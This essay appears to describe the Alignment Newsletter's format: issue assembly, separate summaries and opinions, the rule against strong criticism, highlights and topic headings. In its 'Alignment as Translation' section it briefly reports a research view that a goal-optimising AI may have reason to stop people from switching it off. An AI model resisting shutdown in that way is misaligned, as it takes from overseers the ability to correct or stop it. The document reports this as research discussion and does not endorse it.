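# The Alignment Newsletter's editorial format: summaries, opinions, highlights and topic categories

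## How the newsletter began and how an issue was put together

The Alignment Newsletter was an email digest of research on AI alignment. Rohin Shah started it in April 2018, wrote most of it himself, and sent the last issue, number 173, in July 2022. Each issue consisted mainly of entries on individual papers or blog posts. An entry gave the work's title and authors, then usually a summary, and often a separate paragraph with the summariser's opinion.

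AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend, especially systems more capable than today's. In 2018 Shah was a PhD student at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which works on this problem. Keeping up with the field took effort because new work was spread across academic papers, blog posts and forum threads. Shah found material through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a site for sifting new preprints, according to his *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), the main source on how he made the newsletter. In *Ai Newsletters*, his CHAI colleague Rosie Campbell (2018) recommended the newsletter to people struggling to keep up with AI news. She thought the most helpful newsletters came from individuals working in the field rather than from organisations.

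### Two months inside CHAI

The newsletter began with a suggestion at a CHAI seminar that members take turns finding new papers and sending them to each other. Shah already had a system for collecting papers and was summarising them for his own notes, so he volunteered to do the whole job. To save everyone more time, he added a quick summary of each paper and said under what circumstances a colleague should read it.

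He then kept the emails inside CHAI for a little under two months. When he announced the public version, he described them as weekly, though there had been only five. *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* explains that he delayed the launch because people have a limited willingness to try new things, and a half-finished newsletter would waste some of it. He thought that if two to five attempts by other people had already failed, his own would have been much harder to start, because readers would have expected it to fail too. So he also committed privately to publishing for at least six months, as long as other people found the issues valuable. He admits that he can't point to any good outcome of that commitment.

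The trial changed the format. By the fourth email Shah realised he could not summarise every link he found, so he began sending some without summaries. He also sorted the material into more categories. Both changes are visible in an issue from April 2018, where nine titles have nothing beneath them and three more refer the reader to Import AI, another AI newsletter. Other features, including the longer summaries of later years, settled only after the launch. Shah's one stated regret about the planning is that he didn't study newsletters like Import AI more closely before he began.

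The first public issue, dated 9 April 2018, went only to Shah and one test recipient. The announcement followed, and the second issue had 141 subscribers.

### From spreadsheet to email

Before the first public issue, Shah had moved his reading notes from a Google Doc into a spreadsheet, which served as the newsletter's database. To put together an issue, he added a row for each paper or post he read, with the summary, opinion and other details of the entry. A script he had written then generated the email from the database.

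The script also raised an error if a row had an opinion but no summary, or if the summariser's name was anything other than "Richard", "Dan H" or a blank, which meant Shah himself. It could produce two versions of an issue from the same rows, one for the public and one for CHAI with stronger criticism left in. Shah was pleased with how easily he could change the spreadsheet and script. When the first outside contributor joined, he only had to add a "Summarizer" column and change a few lines of code. Later he added a tag that looked up an earlier entry and inserted the link to it, which he had long been doing by hand.

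Publishing involved turning the finished entries into an issue, sending it out for proofreading, fixing the typos and updating the database. Shah (2019) estimated in *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* that this took about half an hour per issue. Issues went to email subscribers, Twitter and two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Xiaohu Zhu translated issues into Mandarin, and Robert Miles recorded a podcast version.

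Shah saw the weekly email as secondary to the spreadsheet, and thought readers saw it the other way round. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he asked them to think of him as "the guy who maintains a giant spreadsheet of alignment-related papers" and incidentally sends out a weekly "changelog" of what was new in it. Researchers could use the spreadsheet for a literature review, or look up a paper they had just come across and read the summary before deciding whether to open the paper. Shah used it a couple of times a week.

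This accurately describes how Shah produced the newsletter, since the email was an extract from the database. It is much less clear whether many readers used it that way. Shah expected the database, a spreadsheet, to be significantly more useful to him than to others, because the categories matched his own intuitions and he had read far more of the material. It also held nothing from before 2018 and little on agent foundations (mathematical and philosophical work on what an ideal reasoning agent is), which he often found hard to follow. Even so, in 2021 he was still advising busy readers to skip the weekly email and search the database when a paper interested them.

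### AN #105 from top to bottom

Issue 105, from mid-2020, is a reasonable example of the mature layout. Its title, "The economic trajectory of humanity, and what we might mean by optimization", describes the two main entries. The index of issues, *Alignment Newsletter*, lists issues up to number 53 only by number, sometimes with a date, and gives descriptive titles from number 54 on.

The issue opens with a few standard lines that describe the newsletter and link to its resources, the spreadsheet and the audio version, which "may not be up yet". The highlights section follows, with two entries.

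The first highlight is "Modeling the Human Trajectory". Its heading line gives the title, the author (David Roodman) and the words "summarized by Nicholas". Four paragraphs then summarize the paper, which covers the growth of the world economy since 10,000 BCE. Growth has sped up so much over that period that the best-fitting curve, extended forward, approaches infinite output near 2047. The next paragraph begins with the label "Nicholas's opinion". Nicholas finds the paper surprising and isn't sure what to conclude from it, since a plain exponential fits the past 70 years quite well. A second label, "Rohin's opinion", introduces Shah's view. He concludes that explosive growth is plausible, even though it sounds crazy at first. This is the only entry in the issue with two opinions.

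The second highlight is Alex Flint's "The ground of optimization". Shah wrote both the summary and the opinion. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move toward certain target states from a wide range of starting points, even if something disturbs it along the way. The summary works through an example from machine learning and explains why a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle, doesn't qualify. It also cites earlier issues in brackets, as in "(AN #22)".

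After the highlights the issue runs through its topic headings. The largest is "Technical AI alignment", with five subheadings:

- Agent foundations has one entry, on a post by John Wentworth about abstraction. A "Read more" line after the summary leads to the rest of his series.
- Learning human intent has a paper by Daniel Brown and colleagues on working out what people want from their rankings of demonstrations. Zach, another contributor, wrote this entry, and a "Prerequisites" line names an earlier method that the reader should know.
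- Preventing bad behavior has one paragraph on a paper about avoiding side effects, with no opinion.
- Forecasting has a talk by Asya Bergal on reasons to doubt that human-level AI is near, and a list by Daniel Kokotajlo of 47 things that could happen before it arrives.
- Miscellaneous has a second piece by Kokotajlo, on preparing for the conversation in which people decide whether to deploy a risky system.

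A second main heading, "AI strategy and policy", holds a single entry without an opinion. The issue closes with two standing notes, an invitation to send Shah feedback by replying to the email and an advertisement for the podcast. Other issues also had a section on progress in AI more generally and a news section for job advertisements and deadlines, both before the closing notes.

This issue has nine entries, seven of them with an opinion. Every entry has a summary, whereas the newsletter included bare links in April 2018. Shah wrote seven of the nine summaries, even though he had a team by then.

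### Hours and helpers

Each issue took Shah about 15 hours in the first year, or 700 to 800 hours in total. He estimated that he would not otherwise have spent 300 to 400 of those hours reading and summarising. This extra work grew from four or five hours a week at the start to between eight and ten by April 2019, as he became less interested in reading papers for himself.

The first helpers were volunteers. Richard Ngo offered in September 2018 to write summaries on a variety of topics, and Dan Hendrycks joined soon after to cover robustness and uncertainty. Together they spent two to five hours per issue. This didn't reduce Shah's hours, because the newsletter was also getting more detailed.

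In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah considered paying summarisers, or letting anyone submit summaries while he wrote the opinions. He leaned against both, preferring to cover a smaller share of the field. Four months later, on 21 August 2019, he changed course and put out a call for contributors. Issues were coming out only every other week, and he had a backlog of more than 100 articles that he would probably have wanted to include. He added that other work now seemed more important and that reading papers taught him less than it used to. He had also developed "idiosyncratic beliefs" and thought he had become worse at reading a post from its author's point of view, so more writers would bring in more opinions.

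Shah wanted contributors who were likely to write at least 20 summaries over time, including four in the first month. Experts in rarely covered subjects, such as formal verification, only had to be likely to cover the relevant papers for six months. Applicants needed basic familiarity with the arguments about AI safety and had to submit a sample summary and opinion, a task of one to four hours. Payment was possible but not guaranteed, because he had not yet arranged any funding. He also looked for a publisher to take over the half hour of assembly and work on design and publicity, for a total of one to three hours a week.

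The response was good. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), the newsletter had eight active summarisers and a formal application process by 28 September, and everyone who helped could choose to be paid. Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher.

Shah took on six new contributors through the call. By April 2021, nine people besides him could in theory write for the newsletter, but more than half had stopped and the rest wrote only occasionally, so he was again doing most of the writing. He still considered the recruitment a success because it had restored the weekly schedule and cut his hours, and most of the new contributors wrote a fair number of good summaries before their contributions tapered off. He would have had to recruit again every so often to keep the team going. He chose not to, because the newsletter had come to focus on his own view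 of the field and covered fewer articles.

### Readers, rhythm and the last issue

On 5 April 2019 the newsletter had 889 subscribers. This puzzled Shah, who thought that the field's technical and policy researchers could account for 100 to 200 of them at most. He could trace some of the jumps in subscribers, such as the 112 people who joined in the week that Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, tweeted a list of his favourite newsletters. To find out who the readers were, Shah looked up 25 subscribers chosen at random. The largest group was six researchers with no publicly obvious interest in risks from AI, and there were five people he couldn't easily find.

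The newsletter had 2,443 subscribers by April 2021 and more than 2,600 in May 2022, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Alignment Newsletter* for the later figure. About 39% of subscribers opened each email in 2021, down from just over 50% two years earlier, but the number of opens per email roughly doubled, from about 450 to about 950.

The newsletter was billed as weekly but skipped some weeks. On its third anniversary it had reached issue 145, when a strictly weekly schedule would have produced 157. The gap confused Shah until he worked out that he had published every two weeks during the summer of 2019, which he did not remember doing. He had already been unhappy with how the newsletter looked. In 2019 he called it "a giant wall of text", and a redesign in March 2020 broke up the text. A later issue, number 164, has a list of sections at the top and a notice that the views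 are Shah's own and not those of DeepMind, the AI company he had joined.

In 2022 the newsletter stopped for several months. It returned with an issue titled "Sorry for the long hiatus!", for which the Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #172* (2022) gives a release date of 5 July. The issue had no research summaries, only a backlog of job advertisements, prizes and other notices whose deadlines had not yet passed. Shah explained that he had been very busy and was also a bit tired of writing the newsletter. He meant to start again but would not promise a weekly schedule, and the opening line no longer included the word "weekly".

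One more full issue, number 173, followed, led by two DeepMind papers on large language models. The episode list of Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* dates its recording to 21 July 2022. In 2019 Shah had planned to continue for three months after any decision to stop, so that the newsletter would not end abruptly for readers. Number 172 contains no notice that the newsletter would stop, and number 173 closes with the usual request for feedback. In July 2026 the index of issues still ended with number 173.

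## Summaries and separate opinions

The summariser used an entry's summary to report the claims in a paper or post from its author's point of view, and could use the opinion to agree, object, or explain why the work mattered. A summary could appear without an opinion, but not the other way round.

### "Alignment as Translation", sentence by sentence

Issue 94 of the Alignment Newsletter, from 2020, has a short entry on John Wentworth's post "Alignment as Translation". Shah's summary begins directly with Wentworth's argument that if AI systems come closer to knowing everything, what people can do with technology will be limited by interfaces, meaning ways for people to specify what the AI should do. People and AI systems may divide up the world very differently, since an AI might work with detailed low-level simulations where a person thinks in everyday concepts. Wentworth believes that translating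 between the two without losing the meaning is the central problem of alignment. He goes through several ways of doing it, but they only reduce the amount of translation needed, and none of them provides the first translation.

Shah attributes the two main claims with "This post argues" and "The author believes". He states much of the rest as fact, and readers can tell it is Wentworth's view only because it appears above the label "Rohin's opinion". When Shah writes that the proposed solutions "seem" only to reduce the translation needed, the placement doesn't show whether this is Wentworth's own admission or Shah's judgment.

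The opinion is three sentences long, and the last links to a longer discussion. Shah likes the view but doubts that translation is the central problem. If bad translation were the main source of risk, he would first try something like an undo button or an off switch, so that people could reverse what the AI did when it misunderstood them. He thinks this fails because the AI is optimising for a goal and so may have reason to stop people from switching it off.

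If Shah had blended the summary and opinion, a reader could easily have concluded that Wentworth considers translation one important problem among several, which is Shah's position and leaves out the post's boldest claim. A reader might also have credited Wentworth with the argument about off switches. Because the two are separate, someone who finds the entry in the database years later and disagrees with Shah about off switches can ignore the opinion and still use the summary.

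Shah sometimes put facts in his opinions and judgements in his summaries. The same issue has an entry on a competition to train agents to find a diamond in the game Minecraft, and some of the scores appear in his opinion. The second-placed team, which used only imitation of human players, got 42.41 points, while the eighth-placed team, which used only trial and error, got 8.25. He used these scores to qualify his surprise that pure trial and error had made the leaderboard at all. In issue 173 of the Alignment Newsletter (2022), Shah's summaries pick out "the most interesting aspect of the paper (to me)", name the method he likes best and strongly recommend a career guide. He marked these remarks as his own, so they did little harm, but readers could not assume that everything above the opinion label came from the work being summarised.

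### From advertisement to explanation

Shah first wrote summaries to help his colleagues decide what to read. In 2021 he called this kind of summary an advertisement. It states the problem and the results without really explaining how the authors got from one to the other. An explanation also covers the key insights behind the results, defines jargon and adds examples, so that readers can learn from the work without reading it.

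In Issue 94, Shah advertises Asya Bergal's post on interviews with researchers who are relatively optimistic about AI risk. He lists her three takeaways and refers readers to the post for details. A few lines earlier, he explains two models of why scientists share their results, including when a research group would do better to keep a discovery secret.

By April 2019, Shah often wanted his summary of a paper to be more useful than its abstract, introduction and conclusion together. His summaries had grown longer, though he didn't know exactly why. Two years later, he believed he was writing fewer advertisements for papers and more explanations of them. He gave no counts, but he thought the average summary had probably become longer and each issue had fewer of them, so he guessed that the total length was about the same.

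In issue 173, Shah lets readers who only want the result skip the long explanation in the entry on Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues had studied how large a model to train, and on how much text, with a given amount of computing power. Shah's first paragraph reports that Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and four times as much training data. It took the same computing power to train and does better on a wide range of tests. Shah then writes, "You can safely skip to the opinion at this point".

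Readers who carry on get the mathematics. Let C be the computing budget, N the number of parameters and D the amount of data. The assumption is that the best N grows in proportion to C^a and the best D in proportion to C^b. Training cost is proportional to N times D, so a + b must equal 1, and the remaining task is to find a. Shah explains one of the paper's three methods:

1. Train models with many combinations of size and data, and record each one's final loss, a measure of its prediction error.
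2. For each budget, plot loss against model size and fit a parabola. Its lowest point is the best size for that budget.
3. Fit a curve through the best sizes for all the budgets.

This gives a = 0.49, and the other two methods give 0.5 and 0.46. If a and b are both 0.5, then with ten times the computing power, the model should be 3.2 times as large and trained on 3.2 times as much data. An earlier paper had estimated a at 0.74, which implies a model 5.5 times as large trained on 1.8 times as much data.

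Shah's opinion, which makes sense without any of this, considers what the result means for forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. Anyone extrapolating from recent progress should expect it sooner, because the same computing power now produces a more capable model. The biological anchors method may imply a later date. It estimates the computing power needed to train a model whose size is guessed from comparisons with the brain, and a model of any given size now needs more computing power than people had thought.

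The first paragraph also contains a mistake. Shah writes that existing models are "significantly overtrained", whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had found them "significantly undertrained". His next sentence, which describes a smaller model and a larger dataset, states the finding correctly, so a careful reader could catch the mistake. But the better a summary replaces a paper, the fewer readers will open the paper and notice an error. Shah sometimes checked his summaries with authors. In 2021 he asked for feedback on his long summary of a paper about the kinds of mistakes that image classifiers make, and Preetum Nakkiran, one of the paper's two authors, replied that he agreed with everything in the summary.

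Some subjects got a whole issue, which Shah described as the extreme version of an explanation. Issue 121 covered biological anchors, and another issue covered Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of describing how a world can divide into an agent and its environment. Others covered the argument that AI may turn out safe by default, and assistance games, in which an AI has to help a person without knowing what that person wants. A subscriber with no interest in Cartesian frames got little from that week's email.

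### Fewer opens, far fewer clicks

As the summaries grew, the open rate fell to about 39%. The click rate, the share of subscribers who followed a link, fell much further, from 10–15% in April 2019 to about 4% in April 2021.

Shah wasn't too worried, and had several explanations:

- People's interests change, and many who lose interest filter the emails or close them at once without unsubscribing.
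- The fuller summaries left less reason to click through to the original.
- Each issue covered fewer items, so it had fewer chances to catch someone's interest.
- He had done nothing to publicise the newsletter. Publicity brings in new subscribers, who are probably more likely to open emails.

He had already suggested in 2019 that the keenest readers subscribe first, which would pull the percentages down as a list grows.

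In 2019, a click rate of 10–15% among 889 subscribers meant that roughly 90 to 130 people clicked. In 2021, 4% of 2,443 subscribers was just under 100 people. The number who clicked was therefore about the same, although twice as many people opened the email in 2021. Among those who opened it, the share who clicked fell from somewhere between 20% and 30% to about 10%. Subscribers who stopped opening the emails can't account for that drop, because the share counts only people who opened them. Better summaries, shorter lists of links, or a growing number of people who open an email and close it straight away could account for it.

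The figures can't show which of these is right. The open rate may not even be a reliable measure. Early in the pandemic it alternated between below 20% and above 40%, with no values in between, and Shah had no idea why. Data on individual subscribers might have helped. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he wrote that he could use such data to test a related question, whether boredom was lowering the rates, but that he didn't care enough to do it.

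### Why a reader needs someone else's judgement

Shah considered the opinions "probably the key feature of the newsletter". He argued that many papers and blog posts are written more to impress than to convey facts. Even honest published work leans positive, because people write up the ideas they already think are important. A reader from another part of the field can't easily correct for either problem, but a researcher who didn't do the work can put the results in context and help that reader judge how much they matter. Shah thought this also contributed to the success of Import AI and ChinAI, two other newsletters heavy on opinions.

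The first two steps are plausible, though he offered no evidence for them beyond his own reading. The last step is weaker, because someone who didn't write a paper may still have a stake in a rival idea. Issue 94 has a small example. Jesse Clifton had written about what happens when two parties each deploy an AI to act for them and the two systems make incompatible assumptions about each other. Shah agreed that these were hard problems but said he preferred the framing in a paper he had co-written. He was open about whose paper it was and may well have been right, but he had a stake in the comparison.

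The argument fails altogether when the summariser is the author. In 2019, Shah wrote that he worried about "the lack of a fresh perspective" on his own posts and saw no easy solution. His practice varied. When he listed his own FAQ for alignment researchers in 2021, he neither summarised it nor gave an opinion, because it was about how to do research and not about alignment itself. Bergal's interviews were a less direct case, since Shah was one of the people interviewed. He disclosed this in the opinion and endorsed her takeaways in the same sentence. In issue 173, he recommended another writer's career guide over his FAQ because it was significantly more detailed.

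Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks were already writing for the newsletter in 2019, and either could have partly solved the problem by writing an opinion on a post by Shah. DeepMind papers raised a milder version of the problem after Shah joined the company. Two of them led issue 173, and Shah was the only person to comment on either.

### The rule against strong criticism

From the beginning, Shah avoided strong criticism of particular pieces of research in the public newsletter but allowed milder disagreement. In 2021, for example, he rejected one of Matthew Barnett's three reasons for expecting powerful AI to take a long time, and explained why. In issue 94, a contributor, Zach, pointed out that a paper on imitation learning had no ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to find out which of them matter.

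Shah gave three reasons for the rule in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*. First, his criticisms were often too strong or based on a misunderstanding. When he had a negative impression of a paper or research agenda, he thought there was about a 90% chance his opinion would improve after he talked to the authors. He expected the same of any summariser, because authors understand why their approach might be useful much better than they manage to convey in writing. Second, he thought the newsletter probably shaped the views of a significant fraction of the people thinking about AI safety, so he wanted to give space to views he disagreed with and not attack what would inevitably be a caricature of them. Third, he didn't want to alienate people, even with correct criticism.

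The first reason is in tension with Shah's case for opinions, which is that authors overrate their work and readers need an outsider to correct for it. The first reason implies that the outsider's doubts usually shrink once the authors explain. Both can be true, but the 90% is a prediction about Shah's opinion, which can improve for bad reasons. If authors are biased in favour of their own ideas, an hour with one of them will tend to make the work look better whether or not it is. The estimate is a good reason to talk to authors before criticising them in public, but it is weaker evidence that the original criticisms were wrong.

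CHAI colleagues could still read the criticism in their private version. Shah also expressed stronger disagreements on the Alignment Forum, by email and in person.

He conceded two drawbacks. Because he didn't say everything he believed, he was more likely to say something false by accident or leave a wrong impression, which he considered a real problem. Limiting disagreement also gave up one of the main ways a field makes intellectual progress, since disagreement exposes points of confusion. This troubled him less because the progress could happen in the other places where he argued. He also suspected that more fights would have brought the newsletter more readers, but he didn't know whether having fewer readers was good or bad.

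Shah accepted that when public readers found a lukewarm opinion, or none, they couldn't tell whether he had little to say or had kept the rest for CHAI. A commenter on the retrospective thought the rule sensible for a newsletter, but said that the absence of strong negative opinions made it feel less urgent to correct anything. Shah wanted more comments on the newsletter's content. He was getting only one every three or four weeks, not counting those from one CHAI colleague, and the rule may have been part of the reason.

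### Could the newsletter mislead a whole field?

Shah believed that nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, so he worried that a mistaken opinion of his could spread through an information cascade. In a cascade, a belief spreads because each person sees that others hold it, and everyone becomes more confident than the evidence allows.

He thought the risk was small. The newsletter contained so much that only the big ideas he repeated often might stick with everybody. The most obvious was his opposition to the picture of AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on superintelligent AI, but that picture still seemed quite common among researchers after a year of the newsletter. He also doubted that researchers would adopt a whole paradigm solely because their colleagues had, although they might give their colleagues' views too much weight.

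Shah asked readers whether he was underestimating the danger of cascades. One commenter thought it was very low, mainly because the format makes clear that the opinion is Shah's and differs from the authors' view, which discourages uncritical agreement. Shah replied that journalism has the same property, yet people still agree uncritically with journalists. He admitted that those people are mostly not experts, but he mainly worried about researchers reading outside their own area, who are in a similar position, so he thought the analogy "kinda sorta holds". He eventually agreed that cascades were not a major risk, and was glad that this reader, at least, treated "the opinion as an opinion".

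Shah's counter-example is a good one, because a label only shows readers whose view they are getting. It doesn't give a specialist in one area the knowledge to check a verdict on another, and it doesn't protect readers from errors in the summary, which they will naturally attribute to the authors. A reader who repeated that language models were "overtrained" would have cited Hoffmann and colleagues, not Shah.

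The commenter suggested having two or more contributors write different opinions on the same paper. That would probably stop a cascade about that paper, and would remind readers to evaluate other papers for themselves. Nicholas and Shah did this for the economic growth paper in issue 105, but it was not routine. No entry in issue 94 has two opinions, and Shah wrote everything in issue 173.

### The Alignment Journal's reviewer abstracts

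The Alignment Journal, a newer peer-reviewed journal for alignment research, combines the summary and opinion that Shah kept separate. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, declared it open for submissions on 22 October 2026. Under plans the journal published earlier that year, each accepted paper will appear with the authors' abstract and a second one by a reviewer. This "reviewer abstract", now called a review summary, should help people decide whether to read the paper. It covers the paper's contents, strengths and weaknesses, and the kind of reader who would benefit.

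The editors' instructions go further than Shah's rule. He avoided strong criticism but freely said when he liked a paper. The editors ask reviewers to avoid any overall assessment, positive or negative, and to describe a deficiency explicitly instead of calling the work weak, so that readers can make up their own minds. The organisers tried this on the proceedings of a 2025 conference, where leaving out the verdict proved hard. One anonymous reviewer called a result useful but "a fairly straightforward extension of known results".

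Reviewers will also have discussed the paper with its authors before writing, which partly addresses Shah's worry about misunderstandings. The authors can ask for changes to the reviewer abstract and, if the reviewers and editors refuse, withdraw the paper so that nothing appears. Nobody had this power over a newsletter entry, and it could make reviewers more polite. The organisers expected some conflict over the wording at the 2025 conference, but there was very little.

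## Highlights and topic categories

Shah put a few of each issue's entries, often just one or two, in a highlights section at the top and sorted the rest by topic.

### What made an entry a highlight

In April 2021, Shah wrote that he chose highlights by asking, "does this seem good for researchers to know?" About a month later, in issue 149, which covered his editorial policy, he phrased the question as "Does it seem useful for most technical alignment researchers to read this?"

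Because of the word "most", an excellent and important paper could fail the test if only specialists would use it. Shah's example came from learning from human feedback, in which developers train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. A paper with all the tips and tricks for making this work in practice could have a large impact, but many alignment researchers don't work with these systems and so wouldn't read it. Incremental progress on the method could also be very important and still not worth telling other researchers about. Shah doubted that his own editorial policy mattered much to the world, but he made it the only highlight of issue 149 because readers could learn from it what they were and weren't getting.

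Shah also highlighted work he disagreed with. Wentworth's post on translation led issue 94, even though Shah doubted its main claim. Issue 54 led with Michael Cohen's design for an AI that has no reason to influence the outside world. The AI and its human operator share a sealed room, and opening the door ends the session and sets all later rewards to zero. Shah found the idea of putting the operator in the room very interesting, but he was sceptical of the reasoning behind the proof. He also pointed out that Cohen's theorem covers only long-run behaviour and allows arbitrarily bad behaviour early on.

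Shah was already applying something like the 2021 test in April 2018, when he highlighted Matthew Rahtz's account of trying to reproduce a paper on deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error. Shah thought people who regularly did this kind of research probably wouldn't get much out of the account, but he recommended it to everyone else because it would give them a more concrete sense of what the work is like.

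The two wordings of the test can produce different results when a summary is good enough to replace the paper. Most alignment researchers had reason to know that Chinchilla beat a model four times its size, but far fewer needed to read how Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their curves. Shah probably didn't intend the difference, but his longer summaries made "know" the better description of what a highlight offered.

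### Reading only the highlights

Shah advised people who were very busy, or who kept skipping the newsletter because of its length, to read just the highlights. This saved a lot of time but could give readers an odd picture of the week. Anyone who read only the highlights of issue 149 got the editorial policy and no research. They missed Paul Christiano's proposal to study alignment under the assumption that a small number of an AI's decisions can't do much harm, which lets researchers ignore sudden catastrophes for now and focus on giving the AI a good goal.

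In a 2021 survey, readers rated the highlights lower than the regular summaries. On a five-point scale, they gave the highlights an average of 4.02, the regular summaries 4.27 and the newsletter as a whole 4.47. The survey received only 66 responses, including at least one duplicate, and people in the field seemed much more likely to respond than the typical reader. The rating categories also overlap, since a highlight contains a summary. Still, the ratings suggest that these readers found the entries below the highlights valuable.

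One occasional reader found even the highlights too frequent. In the comments on *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, they asked for a quarterly or yearly review of the papers that had mattered most, partly to see whether Shah still rated them highly. Shah considered writing one every 25 issues, which would also help him check how stable his opinions were. He also suggested that the reader take the most interesting papers from a yearly review of the alignment literature and look up their summaries in the spreadsheet, which would offer a perspective other than Shah's on what was important.

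### Titles from issue 54 onwards

In spring 2019, issue 54 became the first with a descriptive title, "Boxing a finite-horizon AI system to keep it unambitious", which referred to Cohen's paper. Nearly every later title also named a topic. Shah had recently complained about the newsletter's appearance in his retrospective. He hadn't mentioned titles there, but a descriptive one was an easy improvement.

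Shah usually titled an issue by describing the idea in a highlighted work instead of copying the work's title. The title of Cohen's post, "Asymptotically Benign AGI", means little to someone outside the field. Some issue titles covered two highlights, as in issue 105, and others were questions, such as "Are there historical examples of large, robust discontinuities?" Exceptions include the titles for the third anniversary and the 2022 hiatus.

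The titles also give a rough record of what Shah put first. In the index of issues, *Alignment Newsletter*, no title from number 54 to number 101 mentions GPT or language models, but seven of the 72 titles from number 102 onwards do. The first of these is about GPT-3 and the last, number 173, is about DeepMind's results. Shah also put learning from human feedback first in some issues. Issue 106 was about testing reward models, which are systems that learn to score an AI's behaviour, and issue 110 was titled "Learning features from human feedback to enable reward learning". He therefore did not avoid the subject, and his example about tips and tricks describes a kind of paper he would leave out of the highlights.

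### The topic headings

Below the highlights, Shah used a small number of main headings, and an issue included one only if he had something to put under it. These are the main headings in a selection of issues from 2018 to 2022, with an entry from each:

- "Technical AI alignment" was the largest. In issue 149 it included Christiano's proposal.
- "Near-term concerns" appeared in April 2018. Its one subheading was "Adversarial examples", inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. The only entry was the title of a paper by Alex Lamb and colleagues on making neural networks more robust.
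- "AI strategy and policy" was for work on what governments and companies do about AI. In spring 2019 it included Charlotte Stix's survey of AI in the European Union, which found a strong focus on ethics but a shortage of start-up funding and researchers.
- "Other progress in AI" was for advances that weren't about alignment. In issue 94, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues trained robots to move by imitating animals. The robots could adapt from simulation to the real world with eight minutes of real data. In April 2018 the heading was "AI capabilities".
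- "News" was for jobs, deadlines and announcements. Issue 173 has an advertisement from Epoch AI, then a new organisation, for a research manager.

The subheadings under "Technical AI alignment" were closer to the way researchers divide up their own work. "Problems" covered work on what could go wrong, such as Wei Dai's list of the main sources of existential risk from AI. "Technical agendas and prioritization" covered arguments about which research to do, including Catherine Olsson's post criticising papers that use self-driving cars to justify work on adversarial examples. An attacker could fool a car by putting a specially designed sticker on a stop sign, but could also just knock the sign over. She thought adversarial examples were still worth studying as a well-defined unsolved problem.

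"Learning human intent" covered methods for working out what people want. Issue 149 included work by David Lindner and colleagues, including Shah, that started from the fact that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. If a vase is still intact in a room full of people, an AI can infer that they care about not breaking it. "Interpretability" covered attempts to understand what a trained system is doing. Abhinav Verma and colleagues produced a driving policy as a program that people could read. In a racing simulator, it did almost as well as a neural network, and it did much better than the network on a track it hadn't seen before.

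"Agent foundations" listed a post by Jessica Taylor in issue 94, giving only its title. "Robustness" covered systems that keep working in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, and in spring 2019 it included a call for papers for a workshop on the subject. "Forecasting" covered predictions of AI progress, such as Asya Bergal's talk in issue 105. Other subheadings, including "Handling groups of agents", "Reward learning theory", "Verification" and "Field building", appeared only in some issues.

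### What the categories were for

In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah said the categories were partly meant to give structure to the wall of text. They also let readers skip to what interested them. One commenter found the section on other progress in AI very helpful, and readers who only wanted alignment research could stop before it.

The other use of the categories was in the database, where Shah suggested starting a literature review from the relevant ones. This requires more consistency than an email, where any reasonable headings will break up the text even if they change from week to week. Someone searching four years of entries needs the same kind of paper to have the same label throughout. The headings changed during that time, so unless Shah relabelled the older rows, a search for "Other progress in AI" would miss papers he had filed under "AI capabilities".

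### Six issues compared

In these six issues the number of subheadings fell over time, and so did the number of entries once news items are set aside:

| Issue | Main headings after the highlights | Subheadings | Entries | Highlights | Entries with only a title |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| April 2018 | Technical AI alignment; Near-term concerns; AI strategy and policy; AI capabilities; News | 9 | 21 | 3 | 9 |
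| Spring 2019 | Technical AI alignment; AI strategy and policy; Other progress in AI | 7 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| 94 (2020) | Technical AI alignment; Other progress in AI | 6 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 105 (2020) | Technical AI alignment; AI strategy and policy | 5 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 149 (2021) | Technical AI alignment; Other progress in AI; News | 4 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 173 (2022) | Technical AI alignment; Other progress in AI; News | 4 | 14 | 2 | 0 |

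The entry count for each issue includes the highlights and any news. Eight of the 14 entries in issue 173 are job advertisements or similar notices, leaving only six on papers and posts, compared with 20 in April 2018.

By the end, the subheadings hardly grouped anything. Each of the four in issue 173 has only one entry, so they served as labels for individual papers. The labels still helped readers decide what to skip, but most of the structure now came from fewer, longer entries and a better layout.

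These six issues are a small, non-random sample of the 173. The highlights section of issue 149 was about editorial policy, and issue 173 was the last. The lack of a strategy section in three of the later issues could easily be due to chance. The fall in the number of papers and posts is better supported, because it matches Shah's own account in 2021.

The early issues also listed each highlight a second time under its topic, with the note "Summarized in the highlights!" In April 2018, for example, Shah listed a highlighted introduction to voting theory under "Handling groups of agents", because an AI might have to combine the preferences of many people. These notes were gone by issue 94, which made the email tidier but meant readers could no longer see which category a highlight belonged to.

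### Papers that belonged in two places

Because the notes are missing, it is harder to tell how Shah classified the Chinchilla paper, which appears in the email only as a highlight. It could belong under "Deep learning", a subheading of "Other progress in AI", because of its subject, or under "Forecasting", because his opinion is about when powerful AI will arrive.

In issue 149, Shah filed a similar paper, which wasn't a highlight, under "Deep learning". In it, Andrew Jones trained AlphaZero, a game-playing system, on the board game Hex, using boards of various sizes. The computing power needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each increase in board size, and curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on large ones with little error. The paper could as easily have gone under "Reinforcement learning", since that is how AlphaZero learns, or "Forecasting", since it gives a way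 to predict performance on a harder problem from results on easier ones. A researcher reviewing work on forecasting would probably want to read it but wouldn't find it under that heading.

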